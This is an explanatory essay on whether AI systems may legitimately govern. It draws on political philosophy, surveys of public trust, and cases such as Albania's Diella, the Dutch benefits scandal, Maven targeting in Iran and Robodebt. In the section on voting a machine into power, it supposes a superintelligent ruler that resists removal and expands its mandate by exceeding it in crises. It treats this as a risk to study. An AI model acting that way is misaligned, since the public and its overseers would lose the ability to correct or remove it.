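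Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity takes away a ruler's legitimacy only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to the public. A minister who hides the reasons for a decision, for example, fails in a duty to answer to the voters. But a machine does not seem to be subject to such duties in the relevant sense, so standards that philosophers developed for human rulers apply to it with less force. Volkov concludes only that opponents of machine rule need a new explanation of why machines may not rule.

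One possible reply to Volkov is that the duties remain with people. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes any legitimacy an AI system has as borrowed from the people and institutions that design it, deploy it and rely on it. If the council installs an opaque machine, the council still owes residents an explanation, and it cannot escape that duty by delegating to a machine that has no duties. This reply works wherever somebody remains in charge. If nobody does, a critic can still object that the public has lost its power to govern itself, even if the machine has broken no duty.

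Lazar explains why this loss would matter. For him, power must serve good ends, follow proper limits and procedures, and be held by those the people have authorised. Citizens must also be able to tell that it meets the last two conditions. Suppose a town appoints a thousand litter wardens by secret computer lottery and keeps no record. When one of them orders you to pick up a bottle, you cannot tell whether the warden is genuine. Lazar concludes that the town has given its wardens no authority. Some philosophers disagree, holding that a government could have the right to rule even if its citizens could not know it.

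Lazar also compares a society that follows successful advice it doesn't understand to a person who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to prosper. This person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why. The comparison is weakest when the machine's success isn't due to luck. Lazar accepts that patients may reasonably choose a treatment that nobody can explain, since trials can show that it works, and patients and doctors want the same thing. But in politics, trials are often impossible, and rulers' interests can differ from those of the ruled.

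Officials could meet Lazar's requirement by explaining an algorithm's decision much as a judge explains a ruling, by giving the rule, the evidence and the procedure. The judge does not have to describe what went on in his or her brain. Officials owe the explanation to the whole political community, not just to the person whose case it is, and it must enable a reasonably competent citizen to check that they are using their power properly. Where secrecy is necessary, as in defence, they can explain themselves to the citizens' representatives.

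Some kinds of explanation can even increase the power of the state. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* considers a program that tells parents what they would have to change to keep their child, such as moving house or giving up alcohol. The advice may work, but the parents cannot question why it would, and they have little choice but to obey. Publishing the technical details mostly helps experts, many of them from private companies. Pamuk proposes that governments instead justify the system as a whole by explaining who gains from it, who bears its burdens, and which politically chosen standards it applies. A council could explain why it lets its benefit program wrongly refuse some people in order to reduce fraud, and voters could reject that trade-off.

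All this assumes that people could understand the reasons if somebody wrote them down. Rost distinguishes opacity, in which people lack the tools to see a machine's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, in which they could see all of it and still not understand it. Better tools could fix only opacity. Rost expects incomprehensibility to be normal in a superintelligent ruler, because a machine that reasoned only in ways people could follow would lose much of its advantage. This conclusion may be hasty, because many mathematical proofs are much easier to check than to find, and a policy that only a machine could have devised might likewise have reasons that it could explain.

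If people could not understand a machine's reasons, law would change. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that AI systems could issue new rules faster than anyone could learn them, write judgments in languages people cannot decipher, or make laws people cannot follow in practice. Rules the public cannot know would be arbitrary power rather than law, however clever their author. The paper also allows that AI systems might make law more consistent, which would strengthen the rule of law.

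### Voting a machine into power

Perhaps the residents can solve the problem by choosing the machine. Elected governments already hand power to unelected experts, such as central bankers and constitutional judges. Stone and Mittelstadt compare three theories of how the people who control automated systems might gain the right to use them. Theories based on consent, or on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, can justify some systems but face serious difficulties. Stone and Mittelstadt find the third theory, authorisation through democratic procedures, more promising and more widely applicable, though it has problems too.

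According to Lazar, authorisation works much like consent and can fail in the same ways. Consent counts for little if people do not know what they are agreeing to. Residents who vote for a machine because its housing policy was good may have no idea how it would handle a riot or a war. People can also withdraw consent, and it must be public so that everybody knows who holds the power and whether the permission still stands.

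Predicting how people would vote does not remove the need for a vote. In a 1955 story by Isaac Asimov, the computer Multivac questions a single citizen and works out the result of the whole election. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that a system that captured people's preferences better than a ballot should not replace voting, because counting votes lets everyone see that each ballot counts the same and gives people an equal share of control. Even a perfect prediction of what people want gives them no control if the machine stops acting on it.

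So a city could validly vote to let a machine decide many things. A vote to let it decide for ever is much harder to defend. The losing side could never try again at a later election, and fifty years later most adults would be too young to have voted on it. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that people cannot use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale destroys the freedom that would justify it. A people that permanently gives up governing itself is in a similar position.

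People sometimes have good reason to limit their own future choices, but this supports giving a governing machine a long term and making it hard to remove, not a transfer of power that nobody can undo. Defenders of a permanent transfer can cite central banks, which governments made independent because politicians are tempted to create a boom before an election. A machine that any angry majority could switch off overnight might face the same pressure to please voters. But a legislature can still change a central bank's mandate. Defenders can also cite constitutions, which bind people who were not yet born when others wrote them. Germany's places some principles beyond lawful amendment, but it does so to protect democracy, which a permanent transfer would end.

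A right to remove the machine also does little good if people cannot use it. Rost imagines a favourable case, in which a superintelligent system tries to do its job, has a narrow mandate, and needs regular renewal. Even so, its power could grow. Legislatures might keep giving it new tasks because it performed so well. In a crisis it might exceed its mandate and win approval afterwards. And a mandate over housing would have no clear boundary, because housing affects health, transport and tax.

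In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator during a military emergency. He could have held power for six months but resigned after sixteen days. Rost notes that a Roman dictator was only somewhat more capable than his fellow citizens, lived among them and had a reputation to lose. A superintelligent machine would have to accept removal even though it could prevent it. Its developers would have to either solve AI alignment, so that it wanted to accept removal, or build limits that it could not defeat however clever it was. Nobody has yet shown how to build such limits. Rost also leaves open the possibility that the machine would decide for itself that it had to step down to keep people's trust.

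Voters must also be able to judge whether to renew the mandate. Rost argues that under a vastly superior ruler several safeguards would fail together, because citizens use the same ability to evaluate a decision, hold someone accountable for it and contest it. One might object that the machine was bound to fail because Rost's standards come from democratic theory. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards, and that anyone who rejects these standards should propose others. Rost suggests limiting such a machine to areas where people can judge it by its results, and having several machines check one another.

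Finally, residents might remove the machine and be worse off for it. A committed instrumentalist would say they had wronged the families who then lost their homes. Estlund and Lazar give reasons to think the residents were within their rights, though Lazar accepts that very high stakes can sometimes outweigh a lack of authority. A vote to take back control of bus routes would therefore be easier to defend than a vote to end a machine's vaccination programme in the middle of an epidemic. But Rost expects a machine's mandate to grow partly through crises, so residents who waited for the epidemic to pass might find the machine harder to remove.

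## Do people want machines to make political decisions?

Researchers can measure whether people consider rule by a machine legitimate, which is a separate question from whether philosophers think it has a right to rule. The results seem to contradict one another. In one widely quoted survey, twice as many people trusted their chatbot as trusted elected officials. Yet when researchers ask whether a machine should take over decisions from people, support is lower, often less than one in ten.

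### What the chatbot surveys found

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that collects the public's views on AI, runs a series of online surveys and discussions called Global Dialogues. About 1,050 people took part in the fourth round, in May 2025. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% of them trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% trusted elected officials to. When asked whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, 38% agreed. The figure for the whole of 2025 was 37%, according to the project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which draws on seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries.

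Retellings of the 58% figure have changed its meaning. The project's report for the year describes it as the share of people who trust chatbots *more than* their representatives, which doesn't follow from the two separate percentages. If 58% trust the chatbot and 28% trust officials, at least 30% trust only the chatbot, but up to 28% could trust both and might trust either one more. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of the same year, 58% is the share who think AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives. That may have been a different question, but the review doesn't explain why agreement was 21 points higher. Trust also varied between rounds. Across three rounds from March to August 2025, 50% trusted their chatbot to act in their interest, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support*.

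The people who answered were not typical of the world's population. The project builds its dialogues with Prolific, a platform that recruits people for studies, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compared a 2024 Prolific sample with a nationally representative one and found that the Prolific users were more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI. Hadfield (2026) scored how closely seven rounds of the dialogues matched their target population, on a scale from 0 to 1. On detailed demographic categories, the rounds scored only 0.33 to 0.36, about 43% of the highest score possible for samples of that size. So the 58% figure comes from internet users who are probably more comfortable with AI than most people.

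CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media*, an August 2026 article, gives further figures from the project, some via Bloomberg. Almost 40% of respondents thought an AI system would weigh their interests more fairly than a person would in a decision affecting daily life, while about 31% preferred the person. Almost half wanted an AI model to help with decisions about local services, such as permits and taxes, but only 3.7% were willing to let AI make the choice. The article does not give the wording of that question, so the 3.7% is weak evidence by itself, though better-documented studies suggest the same reluctance.

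### Helping politicians or replacing them

Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, asked 990 people in the United Kingdom and 2,117 in Japan for their views on AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions, and on AI or robots that make decisions instead of politicians. People in both countries were cautious, but they supported help more than delegation, and the British were especially opposed to delegation. The correlation between the two answers was 0.5, so views of AI advisers account for only about a quarter of the variation in views of AI decision-makers. Many people who welcome AI as an adviser therefore reject it as a replacement for politicians.

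Research from before the current chatbots found the same divide. *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports an online experiment with 572 people that compared decisions by EU politicians alone, by AI alone, and by the two together. Participants thought the existing arrangement, in which politicians decide alone, gave citizens the most say. They saw no difference in the quality of the procedure or the results when politicians worked with AI, but they tended to consider decisions by AI alone illegitimate.

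People's idea of democracy affects their answer. König (2023) surveyed Germans for *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* and found that they were sceptical overall about using AI in politics. According to Pickering and colleagues' summary of the study, people who valued liberal or participatory democracy were more sceptical, especially of AI with a lot of authority, while those who judged democracy mainly by its efficiency and results were more open to it. This split roughly matches the disagreement among philosophers over whether good results are enough to make a ruler legitimate.

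Americans make a similar distinction when decisions concern individual cases rather than laws. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a Rutgers University survey of 5,154 adults, conducted in July 2026, about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision in any of these areas. More would let it assist, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole, but between 45% and 54% did not want AI involved at all. Moral judgement seems to be part of the difficulty. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,099 American citizens, only 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, compared with 32% for unbiased decisions.

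People might refuse to let machines make political decisions because they doubt the machines' accuracy. To set that doubt aside, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans to imagine proof that an AI tool reads medical scans more accurately than a human. Only 3% would then rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on the human alone, and 81% wanted both. If people think this way about government, they would keep the council even if a machine had a perfect record. But the "both" option made the question easy, because people could keep the human without giving up the machine's accuracy. Many may also have assumed that a human check always improves the result, which is not true if the human overrules the machine when it is right.

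The largest comparison across countries comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, which added a question on AI to its 2025 survey of trust in public institutions. It asked people how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) gives the average share who were confident in each:

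| Outcome | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better suited to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Humans keep oversight and the final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where government uses AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

People expected better results more often than a better procedure. The OECD counted an answer of at least 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 as confidence, and 35% of people were confident in none of the six outcomes. It calls this group "very skeptical", which exaggerates their hostility because the group includes anyone who answered 5 to everything. On each outcome, up to a quarter of people gave a neutral answer or did not know.

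Opinion was more favourable when the question was about welfare benefits. In an earlier OECD survey, 40% thought using AI to help process and approve applications for social programmes was good for users, 25% thought it was not, and 30% were unsure. Many people might therefore accept software that handles housing claims but reject software that decides who should qualify.

### An experiment on feeling in control

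Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, investigated why people object, by changing what they knew about the machine. The study starts from principal-agent theory, which analyses what happens when one party, the principal, gives a task to an agent it cannot fully observe. Voters are in this position with their government, and so is a homeowner with a builder. The theory usually assumes that agents have interests of their own. Wuttke and colleagues argue that a machine without any can cause the same difficulties, through three tensions:

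- Assessability: can people work out how the machine reaches its decisions?
- Dependency: could the government go back to human decision-makers, or has it lost the staff and skills it would need?
- Contestability: can someone who receives a wrong decision get it changed?

The researchers recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, matching the population by sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each participant read three descriptions of how their country might handle government decisions, one each on tax returns, welfare claims and bail. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five versions of each description.

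In the human version, officials check tax returns and welfare claims slowly and sometimes make mistakes, and judges decide bail inconsistently. In the benefits version, AI makes the work faster and more consistent. The other three versions repeat these benefits, and each adds a paragraph about a different tension. In the dependency version of the tax story, for example, the tax office has laid off so many auditors that nobody can find out why the AI keeps making errors with self-employed people. In the contestability version, officials sign every assessment but have far too many to check, and taxpayers have to go to court to get a person to review an objection. In the assessability version, the manufacturer keeps the system's rules secret, and critics suspect the system favours the wealthy.

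After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their feeling of having lost control on scales from 1 to 7. The control questions asked, for instance, whether anonymous forces made the decisions that affected their lives. The averages were:

| Version | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| AI with benefits | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Benefits and dependency | 2.7 | 5.4 |
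| Benefits and poor contestability | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Benefits and poor assessability | 2.7 | 5.4 |

The description of the benefits raised trust by half a point, or 0.36 standard deviations, a moderate effect. But it also increased the feeling of lost control by 0.25 standard deviations, even though it mentioned no problems. People could therefore think better of a government for using AI while feeling that they had less say in it.

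Adding a problem reversed the gain in trust and left trust about half a point lower than in the human version. The feeling of lost control was 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations higher than in the human version, a large effect. On that scale, 45.4% of people scored above the midpoint in the human version and 81.6% did in the dependency version. When asked whether the state should use more AI, less AI or the same amount, 45.4% of participants wanted more after reading the human version. After the benefits version 23% did, perhaps because the government it described already used plenty. After reading about a problem, between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted less.

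Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success". AI works well at first, so people trust the government more and the government uses more AI. In the process, it loses staff who could check the system, and citizens become more aware that they cannot understand, reverse or challenge its decisions, so trust falls. This resembles the city that gradually loses control of its housing policy, except that here the public notices and objects.

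The experiment supports parts of this account but doesn't show it happening, because it didn't follow participants over time. The descriptions of the problems were also vivid. One version of the tax scenario says that the authority is "at the mercy of the AI system", and another calls the result a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Participants never read about a human tax office with secret rules and hopeless appeals, so the results cannot separate dislike of AI from dislike of bad administration. The human version also included delays and mistakes, which may have exaggerated the trust that people gained from AI.

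The effects on trust were also weaker for welfare than Wuttke and colleagues' summary suggests. Dependency and poor contestability lowered trust by only 0.24 and 0.20 points, which could be chance, while the benefits raised it by 0.67 points, more than for tax or bail. In the description of the human system, claimants waited four to six weeks for a decision, and some readers may have thought a flawed but fast system was no worse. With only about 240 answers for each version of each story, the differences between welfare, tax and bail may also be chance. The feeling of lost control still rose by more than a point for welfare whenever the description included a problem.

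### Why someone might trust a chatbot and reject a machine ruler

The question about chatbots was whether they would act in the *user's* best interests. A tenant's chatbot can help the tenant write to the landlord, and the landlord's chatbot can help the landlord reply. A machine that sets the city's rent rules cannot take both sides, and neither person can ignore its decision or switch to another machine. Project Liberty's newsletter *Who do you trust more* similarly calls the comparison with politicians "apples-to-oranges" because chatbots are always available and flatter their users.

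Estlund's distinction between an expert and a boss applies here too. In the Global Dialogues, family doctors were among the few people or institutions that participants trusted more than chatbots, but hardly anyone concludes that doctors should govern. The project's question about whether AI *could* make better decisions measures trust in AI's judgement more than consent to being governed by it.

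A machine government would also depend on whoever built it. In 2025, 55% of the project's participants trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34% trusted AI companies. Pickering and colleagues cite a British experiment by Horvath and others (2023) in which people were more willing to accept AI in public services if it was accurate, open and had an accessible appeals process, and less willing if private companies were involved. This suggests that some of the opposition is to how AI would be used and who would be involved, and would weaken under better arrangements.

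Low trust in politicians makes the comparison look more dramatic, because almost any alternative does well when only 28% trust elected officials. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that people have significantly less confidence in governments' ability to balance competing interests fairly and take difficult long-term decisions than in public administrative services. This is the problem machines are least able to fix, because better forecasts would not settle whose interests come first.

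Surveys suggest that despair of politicians does not make people want machine rule. Pickering and colleagues found that people who trusted the government were more willing to accept AI in parliament. The OECD also found that people with high trust in government tended to be more positive about its use of AI, though countries with high trust were not necessarily more positive. In Norway and Estonia, more than 40% were very sceptical. König found that people with populist views were sceptical of AI too, although they might be expected to welcome an alternative to politicians, perhaps because AI seemed elitist and opaque to them.

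A minority would nevertheless give machines real authority. In the Global Dialogues, 28% agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome, far more than the 3.7% who would let AI make the actual choice. The wording may explain the gap, since the question about overriding rules specifies a better outcome but not who would define "better".

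### What people do with political advice from machines

People also use AI more than their stated trust suggests. In a Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 Americans in spring 2026, 51% used AI for research, but only 21% trusted its information most or almost all of the time, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Use had risen from 37% a year earlier, while trust had hardly changed.

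Researchers at the University of Strathclyde surveyed 5,113 people in the United Kingdom, Denmark and Germany. *Եվրոպացի ընտրողները ընտրությունների վերաբերյալ տեղեկատվություն ստանալու համար դիմում են արհեստական բանականությանը* (mitk.am, 2026) reports that 29% trusted chatbots as a source of political information and about 61% did not. Yet 65% of those aged 18 to 24 had used one for a political purpose, compared with 15% of those aged 65 or over. Some respondents had used one to help decide whether to vote.

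People can consistently oppose government by machines and still use chatbots for politics. Checking facts was one of the main reasons people gave for using them, and someone who reads a newspaper and then asks a chatbot about it has two sources instead of one. People who used chatbots for politics also tended to be more politically engaged and to trust traditional media more. Only about 9.6% of respondents said they used AI because they did not trust other sources. But people can come to depend on a chatbot's advice without deciding that it should govern. If most voters and councillors ask the same few models what to think about a rent cap, those models could influence the result even in a country where nearly everyone opposes machine government.

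Stated attitudes can also change quickly. Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, the share of American Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while among Republicans it rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence stayed at about 46%. The reversal between the parties surprised the Rutgers researchers. The White House passed from the Democrats to the Republicans in between, and some people may have been judging whoever they thought would control the technology. In the United Kingdom, Pickering and colleagues found that people on the right were more supportive of AI in parliament, but in Japan the link with right-wing views was weak or negative.

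### How researchers could settle the question

An experiment could test these explanations against each other. Researchers would randomly assign people to be told that a machine advises them on their own housing claim, decides that claim, or sets the rules for every claim in the city. If people trust it as an adviser but not as a rule-maker, their trust depends on whether it acts as an assistant or a ruler. The researchers could also vary whether people compare the machine with a politician, a housing official or a judge. If its advantage disappears when the alternative is a judge, low trust in politicians explains much of the 58% to 28% result.

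Another experiment could repeat the study by Wuttke and colleagues with human offices that have the same faults as the machines. Some participants would read about an AI that gives no reasons, and others about officials who give none. Any remaining difference between the groups would show how much people object to the machine itself. A random sample of the whole population would also avoid the likely bias of Prolific users.

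Researchers could learn more from real choices than from hypothetical ones. A housing office could let claimants choose between a machine's decision today and an official's decision later, and vary the length of the wait. If most people chose the machine when the official took a week, their stated opposition to machine decisions would look weak. But a tenant facing eviction may choose the machine because they need a quick decision, and people who let a machine apply the rules have not thereby agreed to let one write them.

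Testing "failure by success" would take years of repeated surveys of residents in cities that automate at different times. Researchers could also record how many experienced staff each city keeps and how often appeals succeed. Wuttke and colleagues' theory predicts that trust will rise at first and fall as people notice their dependence. If people get used to the system, the feeling of lost control should fade instead. The period after the system's first well-publicised mistake might be the most revealing, because psychologists have found that people often reject an algorithm after seeing it make even a small error, although it performs well overall.

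## What has happened when governments handed decisions to machines?

Governments have already tried most levels of delegation, from programs that advise officials to programs that decide cases alone. A machine's title is a poor guide to how much it decides. For example, a system that mostly helps people find the right form holds the title of cabinet minister, the highest any government has given a machine.

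### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, included an AI system called Diella in his new cabinet and announced that it would oversee public procurement, the process by which a state chooses companies to build roads and supply hospitals. Albania had good reason to try something new. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) cites data showing that prosecutors had pursued 30 former high officials for corruption and courts had convicted 10 officials. Rama argued that software does not take bribes or favour friends. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025). He later said that it is hard to be fair "in a country of cousins" (Koha, *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*).

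Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) had built Diella with Microsoft, and it had already been answering questions on the government's online services site since January 2025. At a conference in Berlin that October, Rama joked that Diella was his daughter and "very loyal to her father". He did largely control the system. AKSHI reports directly to him, as the journalist Nicole Anliker points out, and the president's decrees gave Diella no powers of its own but made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it.

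When Rama presented Diella to parliament, opposition members banged on their desks and shouted until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. In February 2026 the actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice Diella uses, sued Rama, the Council of Ministers, AKSHI and a state-owned company, and asked the court to suspend the virtual minister. According to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026), she said her contract covered a digital assistant and not a political role. The government called the lawsuit meaningless.

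A corruption investigation into the agency itself was a bigger embarrassment. In December 2025 prosecutors placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur's kidnappers threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The development of Diella was not among the suspect tenders. By August 2026 the two officials and two company owners faced charges, and the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property and cash, but prosecutors had not yet indicted anyone. Later that month police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors consider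 a central figure in the group, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026).

Bribery is still possible when a machine makes the decision, because the people who tell it what to look for can take bribes. For example, if two firms bid to build a road and a program scores each out of 100 for price and for experience, one firm could bribe the people who set the scoring rules.

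| Bidder | Price | Experience | Total if price counts for 60% | Total if price counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 90 | 60 | 78 | 75 |
| Firm B | 70 | 85 | 76 | 77.5 |

The program adds up the scores correctly both times, but Firm A wins with one set of weights and Firm B with the other. An official who knows roughly what each firm will offer can choose the winner by choosing the weights, without interfering with the program. Brojka describes a related danger. If the state trains a system on past tenders that corrupt officials decided, the system will keep favouring the same firms, and the results will look more legitimate than before.

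Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. In October 2026 the court refused, mainly because the decrees set no general rule that it could review and the members lacked standing to bring a dispute over powers. But it added that using AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026). In its full reasoning, which followed in November, the court explained that Diella is a computer program with no legal personality and that the decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

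By November 2026, Diella had handled more than three million interactions with citizens and helped issue more than 160,000 documents with an electronic seal, according to its own video message in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. This work is useful and may give officials fewer chances to demand bribes. The same message described the transformation of procurement as still to come. Under a new purchasing model that Rama announced that month, AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, while Diella will keep a virtual file on each business. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama introduces a second system, Gjoni, that will concentrate on procurement, and promises that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand.

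Some praise for Diella came too early. Koha reports that in a December 2025 analysis, experts from the German Council on Foreign Relations credited the AI ministry with making tender decisions more efficient and impartial. But according to the same article, having Diella assess bidders was still only a plan. Albanian law has allowed some automation since 2024, including software that freezes or unfreezes a tender after a complaint, but Brojka found nothing in the law that establishes which institution would be liable if a system went wrong.

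### Advice to leaders and drafts of laws

Other leaders consult machines without giving them titles. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and a French rival, Le Chat, for a second opinion. The computer scientist Virginia Dignum objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. Kristersson still made the decisions and answered for them to parliament, but neither parliament nor the voters could tell which decisions the chatbots had influenced, or how he had phrased the questions.

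Drafting gives a machine more influence than advising does. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT to write a bill to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. The council passed the bill unanimously, and Rosário revealed that ChatGPT had written it only after it became law. The law did no known harm. The councillors could have rejected or amended the bill, but they had no particular reason to check it for a machine's mistakes because they did not know a machine had drafted it.

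Since then, governments have planned to do this on a larger scale. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the United Arab Emirates would use AI to help write and amend laws, and expected this to speed up lawmaking by 70%. The system would also track how laws affected people and the economy, and suggest changes. In January 2026 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Albania already uses AI to translate its laws and align them with those of the European Union, which it hopes to join. Brojka points out that the government introduced this without much public scrutiny.

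Much of the content of the Albanian laws is already fixed because they must match existing European ones, and lawyers can compare the two texts. The Emirati plan gives AI more discretion, because a system that proposes amendments also influences which problems the government notices. AI does not enact the law in either country, so the ministers and legislators who approve a text are responsible for it. How much of it they can realistically check depends on how fast the drafts arrive.

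### Programs that raise the alarm

Brazil has a well-documented success in public procurement, the field that Diella is supposed to enter. In 2015, its Office of the Comptroller General launched Alice, a system that checks government procurement data for irregularities in about 40 categories of risk and alerts auditors before the state has spent the money. Between 2019 and 2022, its alerts contributed to the suspension or cancellation of tenders worth R$9.7 billion, with reported financial benefits of R$1.3 billion. Not every suspended tender was corrupt, and ordinary audits might have produced some of the savings anyway. But because Alice only flags tenders for auditors and doesn't choose the winners, a mistaken alert wastes some of the auditors' time and the tender can still go ahead.

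The Dutch tax authority also used a program to decide which files its officials should examine, with terrible results. From 2013, the program scored applications for childcare benefits by their risk of error or fraud. *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 report by Amnesty International, found that one factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The highest-risk applications went to an official, who could in principle clear them, but the system gave no reason for the score. An official in that position formally reviews the application but has little to go on except the fact that the program flagged it.

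Much of the harm came from what the authority did after a family was flagged. It stopped payments while it investigated, and for years it read the law to mean that parents had to repay a whole year's benefit if they could not prove they had paid their own share of the costs. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €500 could owe the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. Tens of thousands of parents fell into debt, and some lost their homes. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 called the affair an unprecedented injustice.

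The model caused only part of this harm. Many parents became suspects because human investigators had targeted a whole childcare agency, and officials, judges and legislators made the repayment rule so harsh. An unbiased model feeding the same process would have ruined a different group of families. But the model made discrimination systematic, and harder for parents to prove because they couldn't see their scores. Brojka credits the Dutch authorities with eventually working out how the system discriminated, explaining it to citizens and removing it.

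In the United States, a 2026 lawsuit alleges that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency used ChatGPT to identify federal humanities grants to cancel, including grants for projects on Jewish history, over the objections of some officials at the agency that awarded them. If this is true, those officials knew enough to correct the machine but lacked the authority to do so.

### Choosing targets in Iran

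In military targeting, a machine's recommendation can lead to people's deaths. The US military's Maven system, which the company Palantir supplies, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help officers find and choose targets. Officers approve the strikes, so Maven is on the rung where a machine's choice needs human sign-off.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of about one every 86 seconds. The average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because planners can prepare strikes weeks ahead and many teams work at once. But a commander at the top would have had very little time for each target that day.

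One strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

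By 26 November 2026, nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation. The public therefore does not know whether Maven proposed the school as a target, or what the officers who approved the strike had seen. The company that made the AI model did not seem to know whether the model had been involved. How much blame belongs to automation depends on which of three failures occurred, and all three could have. If an old database listed the building as military, planners with paper maps might have made the same mistake. If the system ranked the target highly and officers approved it without looking at recent images, the speed that makes Maven valuable contributed to the children's deaths. If someone had warned that the building was a school and the warning did not reach the right officer, the failure was organisational.

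### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme gave the computer more authority than any of these, because it could raise a debt without an official having examined the case. It was also technically the simplest. It did not learn from data, and its main fault was that it divided people's annual income evenly across fortnights.

People on Australian unemployment benefit report their earnings every fortnight, and the benefit depends on that fortnight's income. The tax office receives income figures that often cover a whole year. From 2015 the welfare agency compared the two sets of records by computer, and where they did not match, it asked people to explain the difference. If they did not reply, or could not find old payslips, the system calculated their entitlement as if they had earned the year's income in equal fortnightly amounts.

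Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. This person claims benefits only in the fortnights without work, reports everything correctly and owes nothing. The computer divides the annual income of A$26,000 by 26 and wrongly counts A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits.

In late 2016 a single person without children received about A$528 a fortnight. The first A$104 of earnings made no difference, the next A$150 reduced the benefit by 50 cents in the dollar, and anything more reduced it by 60 cents. An income of A$1,000 would therefore cut the benefit by:

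(A$150 × 0.50) + (A$746 × 0.60) = A$522.60

Over 13 fortnights, this produces a false debt of A$6,793.80, nearly everything the person had lawfully received. The agency often added a 10% penalty. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady job who earns A$1,000 every fortnight, but it failed for casual and seasonal workers, who are especially likely to need benefits for part of the year.

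Before automation, staff checked such mismatches by hand, contacted employers when necessary and started about 20,000 cases a year. Afterwards the system could start that many in a week. The change also moved the burden of proof from the agency to the people it pursued, who had to prove that they didn't owe the debt, sometimes with payslips from five or six years earlier.

From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal overruled the machine in individual cases, setting aside debts because they found that averaging alone could not establish them. The government did not appeal these decisions and kept the system running for everybody else. An appeal would have taken the question to a higher level and produced a public ruling. The government conceded that debts based on averaging alone were unlawful only in November 2019, when a case reached the Federal Court.

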